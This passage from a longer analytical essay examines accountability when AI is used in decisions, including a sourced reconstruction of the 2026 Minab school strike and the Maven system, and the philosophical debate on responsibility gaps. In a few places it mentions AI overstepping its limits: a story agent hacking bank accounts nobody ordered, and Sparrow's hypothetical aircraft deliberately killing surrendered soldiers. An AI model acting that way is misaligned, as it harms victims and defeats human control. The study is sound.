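Giving vague instructions may also make people less honest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues used a task in which people roll a die and earn more for reporting higher numbers (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nature, 2025). About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine, they set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, so they could seek profit without lying themselves or asking the machine to lie. Only 12% to 16% were honest under this arrangement.

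Together with Carro and Lagnado's results, this suggests a perverse incentive. The user in their story received an average blame of 87 for ordering the hack and 50 for asking only for money, so a vague goal may both encourage people to get a machine to do something wrong and reduce the blame they receive for it. The two sets of experiments used different tasks, though, and cheating researchers out of a small bonus is very different from fraud against a real victim.

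### When is the confusion deliberate?

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that keeps the people affected by a decision from reaching anyone who could change it. For example, an airline passenger who loses a seat can complain to the gate agent, but the agent can't change the policy, and the managers who wrote it never hear the complaint. Organizations can create such arrangements without intending to hide who is responsible. The managers may have wanted only a consistent policy, but they have little reason to change the arrangement once it protects them from complaints.

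In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler similarly attributes accountability gaps in military AI to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". He warns of a "moral car wash", in which layers of computation and procedure make leaders feel that a killing was technically authorized and not their own act. He writes that senior leaders may take part in this process or only benefit from it. These are different accusations, and he doesn't explain how to tell which applies in a given case.

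*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) reports an experiment in which one person could divide money fairly among four people, divide it unfairly in favor of two of them, or let another person decide. The people who lost out could pay to punish the others. When the second person chose the unfair division, those who lost out mostly punished the second person rather than the one who had delegated. People also delegated more often when punishment was possible than when it wasn't. Since the money at stake was the same, the difference suggests that many of them delegated to avoid blame.

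Outside the laboratory, an investigator can look for similar differences:

| Evidence | Suggests that someone wanted the confusion | Suggests a by-product |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Managers discuss a human signature as legal protection. | Managers discuss only cost, speed or consistency. |
| Records | The system logs who approved a decision but, by choice, not what the person saw. | Records are poor throughout the organization. |
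| Response to warnings | Managers learn that reviewers have no influence and leave things as they are. | Managers give reviewers more time or authority. |
| Change in the law | The organization drops its reviewers when their approval no longer protects it. | The reviewers stay and do the same work. |

Each kind of evidence has an innocent explanation. For example, an organization may ignore a warning because fixing the problem would be expensive. Careful managers also will not write down that they want a scapegoat. Several kinds of evidence pointing the same way would be much more convincing than one.

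The NTSB's findings point more to neglect by Uber than to a plan to blame operators. After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in its cars, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's automatic braking available. These changes reveal little about what Uber's managers had wanted before the crash, because a fatal accident gives any company a strong reason to make them.

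Cigna's PxDx reviews show that an arrangement can be partly deliberate. State laws gave Cigna a reason to collect doctors' signatures, and the cost of hiring more doctors gave it a reason not to have anyone read the files. Cigna could have had both reasons without wanting to confuse patients about who had rejected their claims, but the denial letters still carried a doctor's signature. To find out whether anyone at Cigna valued that signature as protection from blame, an investigator would need to see what its managers and lawyers wrote when they decided to keep it.

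## The Minab school strike: several mechanisms in one decision chain

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles destroyed Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children. US military records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, years after it had become a school. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not released its report, whereas Cigna has had to give millions of pages of documents to the patients suing it. Outsiders therefore have to reconstruct the decision chain mostly from what officials told reporters anonymously.

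The most detailed account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Its sources are officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry and more than two dozen other people, all unnamed. Two CNN reports from July each cite three unnamed sources. Satellite images and missile fragments support some details, such as the age of the school and the type of missile. The claims about who knew what inside the military come only from the officials, who may be biased. For example, an official who opposed the Pentagon's staffing cuts would have a reason to stress those cuts.

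Sources disagree on the number of deaths and missile strikes. Bloomberg reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* says that Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 teachers, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. Bloomberg says that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds, AP (2026) says at least one American missile did, and Just Security describes three strikes. Just Security adds that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks, which is strong evidence against President Trump's early suggestion that Iran was to blame.

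### How a school stayed in the target database

In 2013, the school building and an IRGC naval base stood in a single compound. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence went up between them within the next three years. By 2017 the school had its own walls and entrances, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. It is unclear exactly when the school opened, but it was not a secret. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

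An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. According to The Decoder, the military reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The main database dates from the 1980s, and analysts enter much of its data by hand. The Pentagon began using a newer, AI-based one in early 2026, but the full changeover is years late.

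This is a case of divided knowledge. The analyst knew that the site had changed but recorded this where the people choosing targets would not see it. The analyst may reasonably have thought that recording the change was enough. An investigator would need to find out whether anyone was responsible for entering such notes in the official database and, if so, who. Senator Tim Kaine raised this issue with Hegseth in July, asking what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and why the school stayed on the list for years after American intelligence had warned that it should come off (Kaine, 2026).

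The published accounts don't fully support the premise of Kaine's second question. They describe an analyst who recorded changes to a site, not one who recommended removing it. The analyst's note is not public. If it identified a school, anyone who read it would have known what to do. If it mentioned only a new wall and a second gate, a reader might have thought that the IRGC had reorganized its base.

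Accounts of the database entry differ too. Most say it listed the building as an IRGC facility, but according to Newser, people familiar with the operation told The Washington Post that someone had categorized the building as a factory, possibly confusing it with a nearby arms depot. CNN's sources said the information on many targets was more than ten years old. In June, The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Both ages could be right, because an entry can be older than the image used to check it. But the fence, the separate entrance and the soccer pitch were already there by about 2019, when that image would have been taken. If the Times has the date right, either the image was too poor to show them or somebody misread it,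 so old data does not fully explain the mistake.

### What Maven contributed

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, and Pentagon officials looked for strikes that would paralyze Iran's forces before they could respond. The IRGC's navy was a high priority. Staff loaded the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

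Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data. Commanders can use it to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A program that ranks IRGC naval sites highly is working as intended when it recommends a site that is listed as one in its data. People had mistaken the school for a base years earlier, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that Maven introduced the error.

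Officials told Bloomberg that staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, including how well each suited the operation's aims, and that Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. Those times cover only list preparation, not how long lawyers or commanders then spent on each target. Still, someone who spends hours assembling a list by hand has more chances to check an old image and question a detail such as a soccer pitch.

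The officials also said that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It's not clear why they expected this. The opacity here was simple, because they needed to know only which checks the software performed, and they could have learned that from a sentence in a training manual. Because they thought Maven was checking the age of the data, they would have taken the absence of a warning as a reason for confidence.

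Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data that goes into Maven. But they also said that people who use such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract.

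Different bodies handled the data, software and review. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied the outdated data, Palantir supplied Maven, and Central Command's officers created the target coordinates, according to a New York Times report that Human Rights Watch (2026) summarizes. Each can say that finding the error was somebody else's job. Palantir's defense is probably sound on the contract, but weaker on whether the company knew what users believed. Former senior military officials now work for Palantir at Central Command's headquarters, where they keep the software running. They resemble what Müller and colleagues call integrators. An investigator should ask whether any of them heard staff describe Maven as a check on old intelligence, and how they replied.

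After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that review the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these had already caught some anomalies. So a check of the kind staff had imagined was technically possible. That does not show that it would have caught this error, or that anyone had asked Palantir for it before the war.

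### Humans or AI?

Albergotti reported in March that people, not AI, were to blame. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They said the compound would have been a "deliberate target", one the military selects in advance from a list compiled over decades and reviewed by military lawyers. AI mostly helps the military with unknown or moving targets. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at the satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

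His account of how the mistake began fits the later reporting. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also points out that no available evidence shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. NDTV puts more weight on the software and discusses Maven under the heading "The Killer AI".

The officials Bloomberg cited listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes. This is consistent with Albergotti's claim that humans were at fault, because overreliance is a human error. But it complicates his suggestion that more AI would have helped, since Maven was already part of the process, with access to a great deal of data, and the strike still happened. More capable software would have helped only if someone had set it to look for changes in the use of old sites and the staff had known whether it was doing so.

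### Checks that did not happen

The Minab site still had to pass human review. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers look over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice anything odd, they normally ask for a computer-vision program to compare old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone requested this for the Minab site. The comparison would probably have shown the wall and the entrance, but a reviewer who had only the old image would have had little reason to request it.

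Analysts were also trying to update the records of thousands of targets before the war began. They started with mobile targets and those that most threatened American forces, and left fixed sites until later, according to CNN's July report, which Aydogan (2026) summarizes in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. This order makes sense if the main worry is that targets will have moved, since a missile launcher's recorded position can be wrong within an hour, but it did not allow for changes in how a building was used.

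American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, though nobody has published how many people reviewed them. Much of the time pressure came from the military itself. The school would still have been there a week later. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from responding to an attack, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. Commanders could have a reason to strike many sites on the same day, before Iran could strike back, but that would not justify choosing a day before analysts had checked the targets.

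Another possible check was a review by specialists in civilian harm, whose work includes confirming that targets are military and helping to compile lists of places that forces must not strike, such as schools (Michigan Public, 2026). *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched its program in 2022 and ended it in 2025. Hegseth cut the staff from about 200 people to fewer than 20, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although officials later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign. Allam's sources also say that the administration fired inspectors general, the internal watchdogs who could have examined such cuts.

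No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. Officials cited by Bloomberg attributed this to the staffing cuts and to a decision not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine.

According to The New Indian Express, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that AI helped his staff process large amounts of data quickly and that humans kept the final authority over what to strike. Hegseth told senators much the same in April. As far as anyone knows, this was true at Minab. But no public account describes what the officer who approved the target looked at, or for how long, so outsiders can't tell whether that approval was a real judgment or a nominal one.

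### The warnings that commanders may have bypassed

On 7 July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about the age of the intelligence. According to a detailed Romanian summary by Antena 3 CNN, these warnings were messages in the targeting system indicating that some records relied on information that was years old and needed checking again. A senior officer had to approve such a target before it could go on the strike list. Three sources said commanders approved the targets anyway. Two of them said the commanders did this for speed and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. One said the Pentagon was pressing everyone to move faster and that Central Command's leaders did not object.

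US officials have neither confirmed nor denied this. The White House said only that the investigation was continuing, and Central Command declined to comment. CNN's sources were familiar with the decisions but may have had their own reasons to blame senior officers. The sign-off rule makes the claim fairly easy to check, because a system that requires an officer's approval should record who gave it and when. If CNN is wrong, anyone with access to that record could prove it, but nobody has published the record.

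CNN's report suggests that reviewers had reason for doubt. It also seems to conflict with Bloomberg's account of staff who waited for Maven to flag old data, because CNN reports that the databases had already flagged it. The accounts could both be true if the warnings reached senior officers but not the staff working in Maven. In that case, the staff were mistaken about the software, and their superiors knew that the data was old.

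If CNN is right, an investigator could test the decision against the four conditions for a visible human cause. The officer's name should be in the system. The officer had a real opportunity to refuse, since the rule existed to provide one, although pressure from above would have made refusing hard. The approval probably made a difference, because without it the site would have stayed off the list until someone checked it.

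The officer's understanding is harder to judge. The officer knew that the information was old but probably not that the building was a school, because the analyst's note never reached commanders. That is a defense against the charge of knowingly attacking a school, but a poor one against the charge of taking a foreseeable risk, since people check old records because some of them will be wrong. CNN's sources do not say whether someone cleared the Minab record individually or approved all the old records together. Approving them together would have been a larger decision, and it should be at least as easy to trace.

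In that event, a human cause exists and the Pentagon can probably identify the person, but the public cannot because the Pentagon has not disclosed the records.

### Which steps made a difference?

Albergotti's military experts said the site would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school, so the but-for test mostly depends on whether changing one step would have led someone to notice the school.

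| Change to the chain | Would it have prevented the strike? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 note reaches the official database | Probably, if it identified a school | The text of the note |
| An analyst checks the entry against current images | Very probably | Whether anyone had time to reach this entry |
| Staff prepare the target list without Maven | Unknown | Whether slower work would have exposed the error |
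| Staff know that Maven does not look for stale data | Unknown | Who relied on it, and what else they could have checked |
| Central Command plans far fewer strikes for the first day | Unknown | How highly the Minab site ranked |
| A civilian-harm specialist reviews the site | Possibly | What images and records the specialist would have used |
| A senior officer refuses to bypass the warning | Probably, if CNN is right | The approval record |
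| The launch crew questions the target | Unknown | What the crew knew about it |

The answer is clearest for a check against current images, because images from December 2025 show dozens of people who seem to be playing in the school's yard.

Maven's effect is much less certain. Reviewers had missed the mistaken entry several times before the war, when they were under less time pressure. A list staff prepared by hand might also have included the site, since the IRGC's navy would have been an obvious target either way. But without Maven, staff might not have been able to prepare so many targets in time, and a shorter list might have left out Minab. Nobody outside the investigation can tell which is true without knowing where the site ranked.

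The staffing cuts are a difficult case because they were one of two obstacles to a review. If Hegseth had kept all ten specialists but Central Command had still left them out of the planning, nobody on the team would have looked at the school. If Central Command had included the team after the cuts, one person would have faced the whole target list. Suppose that person had seven 12-hour days to review 1,000 targets. That allows about five minutes per target, compared with 50 for a team of ten. Five minutes might be enough to look at a recent image, but probably not to map the civilians living around a site. So reversing either decision alone might have made no difference, though the two decisions together could still have mattered a great deal. Bloomberg says it is unclear whether even a full review would have raised questions about the site.

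The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described an accumulation of smaller decisions and missed opportunities. But if both the uncorrected entry and the bypassed warning were necessary for the strike, each was a but-for cause of it, however many other failures there were.

### Investigations and the unpublished report

A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike, and another American attack on the same day, amounted to war crimes. A criminal conviction requires a higher standard of proof. According to the Los Angeles Times, the mission said American forces had not met their duty to check the target as thoroughly as they could, and that this "went beyond negligence". Human Rights Watch explains that under the laws of war, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must call off the attack if it becomes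 apparent that it isn't.

The mission also found that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. In March, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report published by KSL, had described a strike meant for the nearby IRGC facility. These accounts may not conflict, because planners who believed the building belonged to the base would have aimed at it deliberately. The finding is evidence against a stray missile, and so points to the people who chose and approved the coordinates.

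The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that "the United States does not target civilians", which denies that the US intended to kill them but not that it failed to check. Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base. Even if it was, being on a base does not by itself make a school a lawful target.

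Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military completed two stages of a routine damage assessment within a week, and that these indicated the United States was responsible. Commanders did not order the usual third stage, in which DIA analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One of Cohen's sources said the Pentagon was "in damage control", and recalled the anger at the White House when the DIA's assessment of an earlier attack on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted the president. A US official told Cohen instead that an independent investigation under a general from outside Central Command was meant to replace the third stage. The first source said both could have gone ahead together. There is some support for the official's explanation, since the DIA would have been examining the results of its own outdated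 data.

The general submitted findings to Central Command in April. On 19 May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The US official told Cohen that the findings were delayed because investigators needed to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers. Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened, but one of CNN's sources had said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened.

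In October, advisers to Hegseth told some Pentagon staff that the report would stay unpublished until at least after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials had not made a final decision on timing. A House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks to compel its release. The House deadline is weak because it would not start until someone declares the work complete. The Pentagon says the investigation is continuing, although officials told Bloomberg that it had been all but complete for months. On 22 November, nearly three weeks after the elections, 72news.ru (2026), relaying a report in The Atlantic, said that the causes of the strike were still not public.

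## Does responsibility really disappear?

The Pentagon can probably identify who approved the Minab school as a target, even though the public cannot. Some philosophers think that in other cases a machine can cause harm for which nobody is to blame, so even an investigator with every record and unlimited time would find no culprit.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people normally divide responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

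A machine that keeps learning upsets this arrangement, because nobody can specify in advance everything it will do. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records how hard each kind of terrain was to cross and uses these records to choose its route. It drives into a hole, although the operator gave no command that sent it there and the programmer wrote a sound algorithm. The rover was relying on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias also discusses elevators that learn by trial and error to adapt to events such as a week-long conference on one floor. Such a system has to try things that may fail, so a better programmer could not have removed its errors.

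Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It does so deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow looks for someone to try for this war crime and considers three candidates:

- The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong people. They also no longer control what it has learned, just as parents don't control children who have left home.
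- The commander resembles an artillery officer, who accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But the more the weapon truly chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choices.
- The machine cannot suffer, so nothing anyone did to it would count as punishment.

Sparrow concludes that armed forces should not use such weapons. He thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He considers this the least respect that one side owes the other, and thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why.

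The argument comes down to four premises:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. For some harms that machines cause, no human had both control and knowledge.
3. Machines cannot deserve blame.
4. Blame for these harms is nevertheless fitting.

Anyone who denies that the gap exists has to reject at least one of these. Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* divides people into three groups: those who doubt that gaps exist, those who accept them but see little reason to worry, and those who are worried.

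Sparrow's aircraft acts alone, but he thinks a version of the problem also arises when a human makes the final decision. His example is a fighter pilot whose screen shows icons that a computer has classified as friend or foe. If the classification is wrong, we still have to ask who was responsible for the judgment the pilot relied on. The warehouse analyst who sees only a score of 94 is in much the same position as the pilot.

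### Did nobody have control and knowledge?

Sparrow reaches his conclusion by ruling out candidates one by one, which works only if his list is complete. The list includes the programmers and the commander, but a real decision chain also includes the people who bought the system, tested it, connected it to other software, trained its users and set the score a building must reach to appear on a screen. A defender of the argument could reply that these people could not have predicted the particular harm either.

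That reply overlooks earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone, but he is to blame because he chose to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this tracing. A person can be responsible for something they couldn't control or foresee at the time if it resulted from an earlier choice they did control, including a choice that left them ignorant. A Cigna doctor who signs denials without opening the files doesn't know which are wrong, but only because the doctor hasn't looked. If CNN's account of Minab is correct, the officers who bypassed warnings about old intelligence also chose to leave a doubt unresolved.

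Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen the general kind of harm when making the earlier choice. This condition would largely excuse the programmer who moved the counter at Knight Capital in 2005. Tracing can also lead us to blame someone for a disaster because of a very small fault. If a clerk misses a training session and a death follows years later, the clerk may deserve some criticism for missing it, but surely not the blame a killer deserves.

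Matthias partly anticipates the objection. He accepts that an elevator manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn buyers about the dangers of a learning system. But he thinks society cannot do without learning machines, because simpler ones can't handle tasks like planetary exploration and traffic control. If so, choosing to use one is often reasonable, in which case whoever made that choice is not at fault for the harm. This argument is plausible for a rover on Mars, where a radio signal can take 20 minutes to arrive, but less plausible for an insurer that could have hired more doctors.

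A different response concerns what commanders control. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, imagines a drone that a commander sends to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. It mistakes surrendering soldiers for a threat and bombs them. To decide whether the commander was in control, Himmelreich offers a test. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

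- the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if she gave the order, and
- it would not occur in any of them if she didn't.

The death of these particular soldiers fails the test, because in slightly different conditions the same order might have led the drone to bomb someone else or nobody. But the commander does control whether the drone is deployed, and so whether it might bomb someone. Himmelreich compares her to a killer who has two people at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. Nobody would excuse him because he can't control which one dies.

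Unlike the killer, the commander need not have bad intentions, so Himmelreich adds a case about a mountain rescue. A rescue commander sends rangers up a dangerous route to reach an injured climber who will die without help. The climber and one ranger die. The rescue commander must answer for taking the risk and may owe the families an apology, but deserves blame only if the decision was negligent or reckless.

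Himmelreich's argument therefore shows that someone who deploys an unpredictable weapon can owe an explanation for doing so, but not that they are fully to blame. He concentrates on control, and blame also requires knowledge. If a contractor hid the results of failed tests, the commander would control whether to take the risk but not know how large it was, and an investigator should look at the contractor.

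Himmelreich's test is also useful for nominal roles. The warehouse commander does not control even the risk, because if he refused, a second officer would approve the strike. Himmelreich avoids this problem by assuming that officers' areas of authority do not overlap. Where they do, his reasoning suggests that responsibility lies with whoever decided to send refusals to the second officer, since that person could have made a refusal final.

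Even if these replies are right, there may be some cases in which nobody had both control and knowledge. Everyone involved might have tested a system carefully and still had no reason to expect the kind of failure that occurred. But such cases are much rarer than harms that nobody predicted in detail.

### Can a machine deserve blame?

Of the four premises, the claim that machines cannot deserve blame is the easiest to accept for today's systems. Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it. He thinks none of these would be punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Such a robot would be a moral person, and sending it into battle would defeat one purpose of building it, which was to avoid risking soldiers' lives.

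The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges this part of Sparrow's argument. Some people have proposed giving machines their own legal status, and the European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personhood" in 2017. But punishing a robot or making it liable would not show that the people who built and used it had done nothing wrong.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them. Their commanders don't fully control them either. The comparison is apt, but it also suggests an objection to his argument. People blame the adults who send children into battle, whether or not those adults could predict whom a child would shoot. If Sparrow is right that using autonomous weapons is wrong, then a minister who knowingly orders their use acts wrongly and can deserve blame. There may still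 be a gap in responsibility for particular deaths, which matters to the relatives, but this is a narrower problem than nobody being to blame at all.

### Is blame always fitting?

One of Matthias's own examples casts doubt on the last premise. A technician on Earth steers a rover that does not learn through a Martian sandstorm and, with poor visibility and long delays, loses it in a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. If that is acceptable, it is hard to see why the loss of the learning rover should call for blame. Matthias stresses that learning machines will make such cases more common. That would be a good reason to plan for compensation, but it does not make blame fitting in any of them.

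Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen in war. He objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. Whether a given weapon does this depends partly on how people test it, use it and keep records.

According to *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that some harms are just accidents. They point out that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. In their view, it can accept AI failures on the same terms if engineers make them as rare as is technically feasible and keep the risk to each person low.

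Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people are still arguing about what reasonable care means for AI, so the comparison with bridges assumes an answer to the main question. They also worry that engineers would be judging themselves. In medical negligence cases, courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of what was reasonable, partly because those opinions can serve the profession's interests. Some AI failures may still have no culprit, but calling a failure an accident is a judgment against some standard, and the people who caused the harm should not be the only ones to set that standard.

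Himmelreich says there is a responsibility gap if a machine does something and nobody is responsible for it, but a human who did the same thing would have been. Suppose a program mistakes a grain store for an ammunition depot because of covered trucks at the loading bay, and a careful analyst would have made the same mistake. Few people would blame the analyst, so the program's mistake doesn't leave a responsibility gap under this definition.

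Sparrow avoids this difficulty by having his aircraft kill deliberately and knowingly, which would make a human pilot a war criminal. But Horizon, Robodebt, the Patriot shootings and the Minab strike involved mistaken outputs, bad data or human misconduct, not a machine that knowingly committed an atrocity. Sparrow's argument applies better to an AI agent that chooses a harmful method nobody ordered, like the one that hacked bank accounts in Carro and Lagnado's stories.

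Other critics question whether responsibility gaps exist or matter. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no such gap, because moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. In 2022, Peter Königs challenged those who believe in the gaps to say more precisely when they occur and to explain why anyone should be concerned about them. The second challenge is easier to meet in practice than in theory, because people who run dangerous systems have less reason to be careful if they can always excuse themselves, whether or not the excuse is philosophically sound.

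John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that responsibility gaps can be welcome when every option involves a serious moral loss. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may feel guilty for years, even though neither choice was right. If a machine chose and nobody were responsible, the doctor would be spared that burden. But someone would still have to choose the machine's rule for picking a patient, and could feel guilty about that.

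Danaher's argument also doesn't extend to most of the decisions that investigators examine. The officials behind Robodebt had a good alternative, which was to ask employers what people had earned. Filler fears that military commanders will use AI as a pretext for giving up their responsibility for judgment. A commander who wanted to do this would find it convenient to believe in a responsibility gap.

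### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias and Sparrow focus mainly on blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that AI can weaken four kinds of responsibility, and that systems that don't learn can too.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | People cause harm but have a legitimate excuse. | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. |
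| Moral accountability | People can't explain their reasons and actions to each other. | A doctor can't tell a patient why a program reached its diagnosis. |
| Public accountability | Officials can't explain a decision to the public. | A welfare office relies on a contractor that won't disclose how its software failed. |
| Active responsibility | People don't see their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfill it. | A manager sincerely believes that her product's effects on users' privacy are not her concern. |

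Unlike the others, the fourth gap exists before anything has gone wrong. It can also affect people who know their duties. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know they must use a weapon lawfully, but who have had too little training or cannot resist pressure from superiors to use it in a certain way.

Closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic program misses a tumor, the patient dies, and an insurance fund pays her family without asking who was at fault. That compensates the family, but the doctor still can't explain why the program found nothing, and the health ministry may be unable to explain why it approved the program. If the insurance is cheap, the developer also has little extra reason to test the next version more carefully.

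Technical explanations have a similar limit. Engineers might work out after six months why the program missed the tumor, and the hospital could then explain it to the family. But nobody could have used that explanation while the patient was alive, so the doctor would not be to blame for ignoring it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a commander can be culpable for knowingly sending an unpredictable system on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians, even if nobody can explain its behavior. In that case someone is to blame, but the victims' relatives still can't learn why the system chose those people.

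When a public agency automates decisions, discretion moves from one group of officials to another. Caseworkers used to meet claimants and decide difficult cases. With an automated system, many of those decisions depend on programmers who translate the law into code and analysts who choose the data. This makes public accountability harder, because a parliament that questions only the caseworkers will miss the people who now make the important choices.

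### What the law can do without finding a culprit

Philosophers tend to discuss blame, but courts can also draw on legal doctrines that might help assign responsibility. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* recommends paying closer attention to these doctrines and praises the legal scholar Neha Jain's overview of them.

Criminal law comes closest to moral blame, because a war crime requires a guilty state of mind. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo explains that a failure to take precautions is not a war crime in itself. The attacker must have willfully directed the attack at civilians or launched it indiscriminately. But a gross failure to check a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo thinks the failures at Minab were so obvious, and the result so foreseeable,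 that it would be hard to argue that the people who chose the target did not at least consciously accept the risk.

This goes somewhat beyond the evidence that was public when she wrote in March. An analyst who never looked at a recent image was careless, but may not have been conscious of any risk. CNN later reported that officers bypassed warnings about old data. If true, that would support her view much better, because a warning makes the risk hard to overlook.

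Whether recklessness is enough to convict is also disputed. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in 2003 when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces had besieged Sarajevo. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and many lawyers think this excludes recklessness. So the same choice might make an officer guilty before one court but not another.

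Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be criminally liable for a crime he didn't order if he had effective control over the people who committed it, knew or had reason to know about it, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it or punish them. The doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, so it doesn't apply if everyone below the commander made an honest mistake. It also doesn't fit Sparrow's aircraft well, because a machine cannot be guilty of a crime. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander was guilty through his own choices, such as using a weapon he knew could not tell soldiers from civilians.

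It may also be unclear what a commander should have known about an AI system. The Cove, an Australian Army professional-development site, published a scenario in which a commander has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's AI system, and the commander's legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. According to The Cove, the ordinary law of war applies to this decision, but published Australian doctrine does not yet set the standard the commander must meet when the recommendation comes from AI. The strike turns out to be lawful, but the author attributes this to luck because the commander had to invent a procedure on the spot.

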